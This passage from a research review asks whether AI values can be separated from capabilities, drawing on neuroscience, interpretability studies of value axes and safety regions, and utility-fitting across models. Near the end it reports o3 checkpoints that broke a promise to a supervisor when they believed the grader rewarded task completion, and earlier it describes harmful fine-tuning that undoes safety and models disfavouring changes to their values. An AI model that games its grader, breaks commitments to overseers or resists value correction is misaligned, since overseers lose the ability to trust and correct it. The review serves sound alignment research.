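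*Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 2.6 to 34.8 per cent of Parkinson's patients for impulse control disorders as a whole. For gambling alone, *The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives rates of 1.7 to 6.1 per cent in Parkinson's disease and 0.9 to 2.5 per cent over a lifetime in the general public. Such behaviour contrasts with patients' usual temperament, which, according to the same review, doctors generally describe as cautious, rigid and uninterested in novelty.

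In the PRISM survey, all these behaviours were more common among people taking dopamine agonists than among people who had never taken one, and most were also more common among current users than among former users. This suggests that the drugs contribute, but the survey was not a randomised trial. Age at onset, depression and a personal or family history of addiction also affect the risk of gambling.

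A Parkinson's patient who starts gambling may want to gamble more than before, or may want to stop but be unable to. Gatto and Aldinio (2019), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, define impulse control disorders by a failure to resist an impulse, which makes them problems of control. Toś, Grażyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Impulse Control Disorders in the Polish Population of Patients with Parkinson's Disease*, describe an inability to resist and a strong desire for the activity, so wants may change too. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, dopamine and related systems can make a cue more attractive without making the reward more pleasant, which supports the view that wants change.

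Dopamine may also act as a learning signal. If so, a drug that weakened the signal for a disappointing outcome could leave a gambler expecting to win more often than he does. His value estimates would then be wrong while his wants stayed the same. We can't tell from rates of gambling alone whether the cause is this mistaken expectation, a stronger desire or weaker control. Knowing what the patients expected to win and whether they wished they could stop would help separate these explanations.

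### An innate steering system

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of the brain that would explain the salt experiment. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system makes up most of the brain, including the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and most of the striatum, and starts life with no useful knowledge of the world. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes wire it to treat some things as good, such as sweet tastes, and others as bad, such as pain.

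In Byrnes's explanation of the salt experiment, the rat's learning system has learned to predict a salty taste when the lever appears. It sends this prediction to the steering system, which also monitors the body's sodium. When sodium is low, the steering system assigns the prediction a positive value and the rat approaches the lever. The steering system can do this without any information about levers because it only needs a signal that salt is coming.

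This works because the tongue detects salt, so the learning system can compare its prediction with the actual taste and learn to send the right signal. The body has no such detector for dishonesty or a friend's admiration. Alex Turner argues in *Human Values and Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022) that genes cannot easily refer to concepts that each brain learns for itself, because they cannot specify where in the brain a given concept will end up. Byrnes regards the same difficulty for social instincts as an open problem.

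Byrnes's anatomical boundary is also open to dispute. He places the amygdala in the learning system, but Murray and Fellows describe innate mechanisms as a major influence on its processing. They note that many primates respond defensively to snakes even if they have never met one. Robinson and Berridge add that a hormone released during sodium shortage acts on neurons in the amygdala as well as in the brainstem. Byrnes could move the boundary and keep the general idea, but the division would then match the brain's anatomy less neatly.

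Even if Byrnes is right, some of an adult's values lie outside the steering system. A woman who wants to cure malaria must have learned the concept of malaria, and in Byrnes's account such wants attach to concepts in the learning system. His proposal therefore separates the innate sources of wants from knowledge, but the wants that develop from those sources can depend on what a person has learned.

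### Intelligence, patience and risk

If values and capabilities varied independently among people, intelligence would not predict what someone wants. *Delay Discounting and Intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. More intelligent people were more patient on average, but intelligence accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in discounting. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57 per cent of people with above-average intelligence are also more patient than average, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated.

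*Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which about 1,000 adults in Germany made choices involving real money. People who scored lower on two short cognitive tests were less patient and less willing to take risks. Both relationships held after accounting for education, income and limits on borrowing.

These choices may partly reflect skill. Suppose someone can have €100 now or €110 in a year. A person who works out that waiting earns 10 per cent, and knows that her bank pays 2 per cent, has a reason to wait even if she is no more patient than someone who doesn't work it out. Trust matters too, because a person who doubts that the later payment will arrive should take the €100 now. A correlation between test scores and choices therefore doesn't by itself show that capability and values are linked.

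Mistakes can produce a similar illusion. Suppose a man chooses ten times between a gamble and a sure sum that rises each time. If he chose carefully, he would take the gamble seven times. If he instead answers a fifth of the questions by tossing a coin, he will take it 6.6 times on average and look more cautious than he is. If the sure sums were higher and he would carefully choose the gamble only three times, the same carelessness would raise his average to 3.4 and make him look bolder. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested this with a large sample of Danes in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. By changing the list of choices, they could make caution appear more or less common among people with higher cognitive test scores. They concluded that cognitive ability was related to random choice rather than to attitudes to risk.

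## Where language models store evaluations and skills

The storage and dissociation tests are much easier to run on language models than on brains. Neuroscientists can record only a small share of a brain's cells and have only crude ways of silencing cells. Anyone with a copy of a language model can read every number inside it, change any of them, and run the model again on the same text. However, nothing labels those numbers as skills, estimates or wants.

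A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. Each position in the list is a *unit*, which some papers call a neuron. Activations change with the text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

### Probing, steering and ablation

A *linear probe* predicts some fact from a layer's activations by multiplying each one by a number and adding up the results. Researchers fit these numbers to examples and leave the model unchanged. The numbers define a *direction* in the space of possible activations. For example, if a layer has two units and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), activations of (5, 0) give a reading of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.

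*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. In this example, adding twice the direction gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises the reading to 5.

*Ablation* means removing something, by setting chosen units to zero or by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along a direction. Here that part is 3 × (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which gives a reading of 0.

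Each method can mislead. A probe may find information that the model doesn't use in its answers. For example, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that models can encode which of two events causes the other but fail to express it when asked a yes-or-no question. Steering is also unreliable. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried to steer two models towards various writing preferences, with varying success.

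Any large disturbance can damage a model, so ablations need a fair comparison. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on maths. They found internal features that differed between the two versions and reappeared when they repeated the analysis. But removing these features had no more specific effect on the task than a random ablation of the same magnitude.

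### An axis for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a value estimate in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. A larger model wrote the player's turns, so the researchers could decide when the player would discover the rule and start satisfying it at the first attempt.

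The researchers focused on the first new paragraph after the discovery. The player has not satisfied the rule until the dash appears, at which point success is assured. They ran Qwen on the text, averaged its activations over the tokens after the dash, and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. They then averaged this difference across all the conversations to get the *value axis*. When they tried 25 new rules, a token from after the rule was satisfied scored higher on the axis than one from before more than 95 per cent of the time.

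Tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so the axis might partly reflect position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have picked up irrelevant components like this. But the axis also behaved like a value estimate in tasks that didn't involve hidden rules.

The researchers asked the model whether its answers to 455 maths competition questions were correct. "Yes" scored higher on the axis than "no", and this reversed when they asked whether the answers were incorrect, so the axis does not simply track agreement. Scores were lower in solutions where the model backtracked with words like "Wait", and fell sharply just before it backtracked. In programming tasks, correct code tended to score higher than code with bugs or shuffled lines.

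Steering had matching effects. Raising the model's activations along the axis made it say more often that its solution would succeed, backtrack less, and write shorter code with fewer comments. Lowering them made it backtrack more and fill its code with rambling explanations. Steering changed how readily the model stuck with its current approach, while the task stayed the same.

Scores on the axis also change with the model's skill. After the model was fine-tuned on primary-school maths problems, its scores rose for correct answers to new problems of that kind, but not for answers to harder ones. A value estimate should rise with this kind of training, because an agent's chance of success depends partly on its skill.

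### Training a model to prefer a word

Jiang and colleagues then used preference optimisation to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. The copies picked their word 88 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent before training. The share of trials in which a copy's word scored highest on the value axis rose from 21 to 36.2 per cent, although training had rewarded only the choice.

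The new preference also affected unrelated work. When the researchers told 20 of the copies to use their preferred word in naming functions and variables, the copies explained their code less, with fewer comments and fewer lines, as they would if steered upwards along the axis. Using other words made little difference. Copies trained to avoid a word explained their code more when they had to use it.

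Even so, the value axis is probably not where the copies store their preference. They picked the preferred word in 88 per cent of trials, but it scored highest in only 36.2 per cent, so in at least half of the trials they chose it even though another word scored higher. The researchers also took these scores from the word as it appeared in the model's own answer. When they measured it in the user's list of options instead, training ten of the copies hardly changed how often it scored highest (19.3 per cent before and 20.2 per cent after).

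Steering gave a similar result. When the researchers raised an option's value where it appeared in the prompt, the original model did not choose that option more often. They concluded that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable an option is.

A second direction did affect choices. Jiang and colleagues built this "boundary axis" by comparing a paragraph written after the first +1 with one written before any positive feedback. When they steered an option along this axis in the prompt, the model chose that option 44.1 per cent of the time, up from 37.7 per cent. They suggest that the axis represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. That is closer to a want, but the effect is small, and a model could predict approval without wanting it.

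Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found a similar axis using a different method. They trained language models to move through mazes of emoji chosen for having no good or bad associations. One emoji brought a reward and another a punishment. From the trained models they extracted directions for rewarded and punished moves, and these also tracked whether answers to maths and general-knowledge questions were correct. Steering along these directions also changed confidence and backtracking in models that had not been trained on the mazes.

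The axis therefore existed before the maze training, which used it. Han and colleagues describe it as representing how well or badly things are going for the model's goals. One of them told a reader he doubted that the models "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team had not studied this rigorously. If he is right, a model can use a general representation of success to learn to pursue something in one setting without coming to value it in others.

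### Units that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) asked whether a few units carry the value estimate. They trained a probe to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its answer would be correct. The probe was a small two-layer network, so it could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. When they kept only the 1 per cent of units with the largest weights in the probe, its predictions remained about as accurate. They call these units "value neurons", by analogy with value cells in the brain.

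These early predictions were only moderately good. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the probe scored the first higher about 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Using only the length of the question gave 62 per cent. Predictions from the end of the model's answer were better, mostly above 80 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks whether a reasoning step made success more or less likely. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported that Llama 3 70B, a larger model, used a form of learning based on such changes.

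Xu and colleagues then set the value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a model with about 7 billion weights that had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths. The table shows the resulting accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems on which the unaltered model scores 75.2 per cent.

| Layer | Accuracy without the value neurons | Accuracy without as many random units |
|---|---|---|
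| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

To see whether the damage was specific to reasoning, the researchers also tested factual recall after zeroing the units in layer 2. Accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another. Accuracy on an easier set of maths problems dropped from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent.

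Two things weaken this evidence for a specialised system. Removing the units did less harm to maths in layer 2 than in the other three layers, so recall might not survive the same treatment in layer 5. Reasoning also takes many more steps than recall, so general damage could look like damage to reasoning. If each step still had a 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get 97 per cent of one-step answers right, but only about 40 per cent of answers that need 30 correct steps in a row.

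Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary. They do not know whether probes trained on different samples of the model's answers would pick out the same units. Some of the units may also matter because their activations are unusually large, in which case zeroing random units would disturb the model too little to be a fair comparison. In layer 2, zeroing the value neurons did far more harm than zeroing several kinds of unusually large or influential units, but Xu and colleagues did not report these comparisons for the other three layers.

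The units seem to be present before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues ran the same search on the original model and on the version trained on maths, and about 44 per cent of the selected units were the same. Two random selections would share about 1 per cent.

*The Value Axis* and the work on value neurons are both about value estimates, not values, so finding a model's value neurons would not reveal its goals. If Xu and colleagues are right about what these neurons do, removing them deprives the model of an estimate of success that it needs to reason, so value estimates are hard to separate from capability.

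### Whether safety training has its own weights

A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is closer to a value, because it affects which tasks the model will do. If developers could find the weights responsible for it, they could protect those weights while teaching the model new skills.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues claimed to have found small regions of this kind that could be separated from the weights behind a model's general usefulness. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, explain that the method scores every weight by how much it contributes to safe replies and keeps the highest-scoring few per cent. Repeating this with ordinary requests gives a "utility region", which researchers can subtract from the safety region. Two later studies found that freezing a safety region during further training preserved safety,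 but Wei and colleagues had found that harmful training could still undo the model's safety when their region was frozen.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety depends on distinct directions in the weights of five open models. They compared each model's weights before and after its developer's alignment training, and ranked directions by how much of the change lay along them. If safety depends on particular directions, they should be the top-ranked ones. They then trained the models further and examined how the new weight changes related to those directions.

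In one experiment, researchers further trained a model on a mixture of 80 per cent maths problems and 20 per cent harmful examples. They kept only the part of the resulting change that lay along certain directions. A separate language model rated how harmful the trained model's replies were, from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with about 1.5 billion weights.

| What the researchers kept of the further training | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
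|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 1.55 |
| A random half of the directions | 53% | 1.63 |
| The half that alignment training had changed most | 55% | 1.80 |
| Everything | 60% | 2.16 |

The directions that alignment training had changed most carried more of both the new maths skill and the new harmfulness than random directions did. When the researchers removed the change along those directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness both fell. Compared with removing the change along random directions, this reduced accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. They concluded that these directions affect learning in general and are not specific to safety.

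Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety region elsewhere by measuring how far different kinds of training change the same directions. If safety had its own region, alignment training and harmful training should both change it, in opposite ways. But the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from maths training. They then compared activations and found that those from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from maths prompts.

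These overlap measurements compare the directions along which weights or activations vary most, so they can miss small but consistent differences. Harmful prompts and maths prompts may vary mainly in the same ways, such as length and grammar, and still differ reliably along one minor direction. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering along a single direction controlled refusals. A model can therefore have a direction that influences refusals without a separate region for safety.

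Li and colleagues tested whether different datasets lead to the same region. They applied four published methods to ten datasets of harmful requests and measured overlap as the number of components found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. If 30 weights were in all ten regions and 100 were in at least one, the overlap would be 0.3. If every dataset led to the same region, the overlap would be 1.

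| Method | Looks for | Overlap | Overlap after subtracting the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small add-on matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for the first two methods, different cut-offs. The researchers could not reproduce the results of the fourth published method, which looks for whole layers. (SNIP and Wanda are two ways of scoring weights within the method from 2024.)

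The overlaps are lower than a fixed region would produce, but higher than chance would. Ten random selections of 1 per cent of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common. The methods find something that recurs, but the utility column suggests that much of it also matters for ordinary requests.

The overlap that remains depends partly on the dataset. Nine of the ten datasets came from a single source. With SafeNeuron on a Llama 3 model, adding the last of these nine to the others reduced the overlap by only 3.3 per cent, which made the method appear to be converging on a stable region. Adding the dataset from a different source last reduced the overlap by 23.7 per cent.

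Li and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour may vary with the request, or that other parts may take over when someone freezes a region. They also say their results concern how consistent the methods are, and do not show that the methods fail where others have used them.

Some overlap between safety and usefulness is unavoidable, because a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it for that reason. A locksmith who refuses to help burglars has to be able to tell them from tenants who have lost their keys. If he lost that ability, he might let burglars in, even though he was no more willing to help them than before. Even a factored agent uses its world model whenever it acts on its values. Shared weights for safe and useful behaviour are therefore good evidence that safe behaviour as a whole has no separate region, but weaker evidence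 that the model's values are mixed with its knowledge.

### What would count as a store of values

Li and colleagues propose three requirements for a real safety region. Altering it should change how safely the model behaves, altering it should leave other abilities intact, and different datasets should identify the same region. A store of values would need to meet similar requirements, and altering it would also need to change what the model wants without changing what it believes or how confident it is.

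Suppose a travel assistant usually recommends the cheaper of two flights, and researchers think they have found where it stores a preference for saving money. They edit that part, and the assistant starts recommending the faster flight. To show that they changed a value, they should check that the assistant still reports fares correctly and can still find the cheapest flight when told to. If it now gets the fares wrong, the edit may have changed its beliefs. The edit to the maze network may have done this by making the cheese appear to be somewhere else. The new preference should also affect choices about trains and hotels, since a change limited to flights could be a change of habit. Random edits of the same size should not have these effects.

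A direction that predicts a model's choices may not represent its preferences. For instance, if an assistant often picks maths tasks, a probe could predict its choices just by detecting maths. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* looks for representations of preference in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and raises the general problem of how to tell evaluative representations from non-evaluative ones.

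*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an ablation test on the same model. Steering could influence which of two options the model chose, but removing the preference direction left 98 to 99 per cent of its choices unchanged. Removing a random direction left 75 to 97 per cent unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the model's choices depend on many other directions, so it can still choose when one is missing.

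Values spread out in this way could still be separable in principle, as they were in the agent that stored only the sum and difference of its map and its want. But that agent had just two numbers, and the engineer knew how they encoded the map and the want. In a language model, researchers would have to find most of the directions involved and change them together, and each additional direction they changed could also carry information the model needs for its skills.

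## Whether more capable language models have different values

Researchers can also look for a link between values and capabilities by comparing many models. If more capable models consistently have different values from less capable ones, values and capabilities may not vary independently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such trends in 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary. They measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

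### Fitting a utility to every outcome

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they sampled about 9,000.

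They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one answer to the next, with an average *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The chance that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into ½. Suppose a fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.2 and a kayak 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The difference between the averages is 1 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should pick the fall in poverty with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time.

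Mazeika and colleagues chose the averages and standard deviations that best matched the model's answers, then checked the fit by predicting choices they had left out. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of these choices correctly. The same procedure scored 50.3 per cent on a program that answered at random.

### Coherence, convergence and content

The results support three claims that are easy to confuse.

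| Claim | What changed as models became more capable |
|---|---|
| Preferences become more coherent | Their choices fitted a single ranking better, and circular preferences fell below 1 per cent in the largest models |
| Preferences converge | Different models' utilities became more alike |
| Preferences change in content | Models became more averse to coercive power and to large changes in their own values |

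A model that always ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water is coherent, but so is a model with the opposite ranking. We therefore can't tell what a model wants from the fact that its preferences are coherent. If models' preferences converge as they become more capable, at least some of the more capable models must have different preferences from less capable ones, but we still can't tell which outcomes they prefer.

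The evidence for coherence also includes gambles. In more capable models, the utility fitted to a gamble was closer to its expected utility.

The researchers measured convergence by comparing each model's list of utilities with every other model's. They suggest that the lists become more alike because developers train their models on overlapping text. This would fit Heylighen's view that language models absorb values along with knowledge.

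The researchers rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and whether using that power would involve force. Utility generally had a stronger negative correlation with coercive power in more capable models, with some exceptions. Its correlation with non-coercive power was moderately positive and showed no trend with capability.

To study changes in values, Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which a model's preference reverses. For example, a model that prefers a kayak to a mug might consider a future in which it prefers the mug. The larger the difference between the model's utilities for the two items, the more drastic the reversal. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank drastic reversals below mild ones. The researchers note that this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

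### What else differs between large and small models

These trends do not show that capability itself changes values, because large and small models also differ in their data and post-training. All the models compared were chat models, so all had gone through post-training. If developers put more effort into training their best models to reject violence, those models would be more averse to coercive power even if capability had no effect on values.

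Coherence may also be a capability. A model that sometimes misreads "poverty declines" as bad news will make inconsistent choices, even if its preference for less poverty is as strong as that of a model that reads more accurately.

Such mistakes could also make values appear to converge as models become more capable, even when they don't. Suppose two models have identical values, but random error accounts for half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities. Their utilities will have a correlation of about 0.5. If two more capable models also have identical values, but error accounts for only a tenth of the variation, the correlation will be about 0.9.

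In less capable models, random error would also weaken the correlations with coercive power and with drastic reversals. But it probably can't explain all the results, because less error should also have strengthened the correlation with non-coercive power, which showed no trend.

### Whether the question creates the preference

In the most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the utility of saving *N* people from a given country with a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, and calculated exchange rates between countries from these curves. On such a curve, a small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate. If *a* is 0.3 for both countries, a difference of 0.69 in *b* means that saving ten people from one country has the same utility as saving one from the other.

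In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving people from different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose the neutral answer for every pair of the 11 countries. Khan and colleagues averaged these ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not exactly repeat the original experiment.

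Mazeika and colleagues found that a model without a clear preference between two outcomes often always picks "A" or always picks "B", whichever outcome comes first. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, and it made the fitted utilities more accurate. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries in this way, its forced choices should have come out about even, but they did not. The researchers also noted that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country if asked directly.

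Both results could therefore be right, because GPT-4o may lean towards some countries when it has to choose but decline to choose when it is allowed to decline. Khan and colleagues think such leanings are largely a product of the question. To find out whether they are values, we need to know whether they affect anything else the model does.

The original question also left unclear whether saving one group meant letting the other die. When one reader reran the experiment and stated in each option that the other group would die, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The first author replied that the team had meant to ask about the state of the world that each outcome implies. He agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

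Researchers disagree about how much wording matters. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a smaller version of it had stable utilities across seven languages and several phrasings of the question. These findings are compatible, because a model may prefer a fall in poverty to a mug however the question is phrased, yet change its answer when the options are close in value. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries also shifts with the context in which it is deployed.

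### Coherence in newer models

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test of coherence. They took outcomes from the original study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, an outcome about a new park might range from a neglected patch of grass to a large garden. They had 100 such ladders and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes.

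A model should choose a better version of an outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that alternative. If it chooses the fourth version 50 per cent of the time and the fifth, which is better, 48 per cent of the time, it fails the test for that ladder of versions and that alternative. The models averaged 59.5 per cent on this test, although they nearly always picked the better version when comparing two versions directly.

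The table shows results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest. The last two columns show how often the model's choices had a statistically clear trend as the versions improved.

| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
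| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The middle-sized model was the most coherent both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not simply increase with size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, which also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning affected coherence more than size did, which supports the idea that coherence is partly a skill.

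However, a model also passes if its choices never change. If it would rather cure a disease than have any of the seven parks, it always chooses the cure and passes. Those choices are coherent but reveal little about how it ranks the parks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but the lowest rate of clear trends, 58.0 per cent. Reasoning also made clear trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from choices that respond less to the differences between versions.

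### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the preferences models show when choosing between "A" and "B" carry over to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the preferences carry over, but the questions were all hypothetical.

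In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Even Qwen3.5 9B, a fairly small model, scored 93.6 per cent, so small models can now be nearly as coherent as large ones on this measure.

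The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the pieces without being told which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
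|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when someone asked them to, but not clearly better work when success would bring about an outcome they preferred. This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as motives, because each model had the same task and the same skill in both cases. Outcomes can still affect performance, since the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. Preferred outcomes may have made no clear difference because the models doubted that the sponsor existed, or because they were already trying as hard as they normally do for any user.

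Preferences measured by questionnaires may not predict choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from standard questionnaire-style tasks and from strategic games, and found that the questionnaire estimates did not directly carry over to the games. Trends in stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of trends in what models will do.

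### Whether mistakes become more goal-directed

If capable models increasingly pursued goals of their own, we might expect their mistakes to become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

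The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, a model's errors were less consistent when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same.

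Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. But on the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy.

A model can become more reliable while scatter, or variance, makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The total error falls from 8 to 3, but the share due to variance rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. The larger of these networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably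 over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that stated preferences become more coherent, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes in a long programming task. The results come from tasks where the right answer was clear and where, in the researchers' view, training had not rewarded the wrong thing. The researchers warn that bias could come to dominate if developers train capable models on badly chosen objectives.

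Even a consistent mistake need not reflect an unwanted goal, because it may come from a false belief, as the CoinRun agent's might have.

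## Whether training a skill changes a model's values

Comparing large and small models can't show how capability affects values, because the models differ in too many other ways. Researchers can learn more by measuring one model's values before and after training that is meant only to improve a skill.

### Testing whose preferences a model follows

Reinforcement learning on maths or code uses a *grader*, a program that scores each attempt. A model may learn to do what the user asked, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the user asked for, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned, just as the CoinRun agent could look as if it wanted the coin.

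*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about the grader. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition applies whether the model wants approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

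The researchers generate thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a fictional world where the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. They train one copy of the model to predict this text, and a second copy to predict text from a world where these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If the first tends to write comprehensions and the second tends to write loops, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

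The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. They also always describe two parties whose preferences conflict. When the researchers described one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, and concluded that the leadership must want them too. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users would like it.

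To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers had found a preference for pleasing users the hardest to train.

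### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

In one test, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool during a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

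| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

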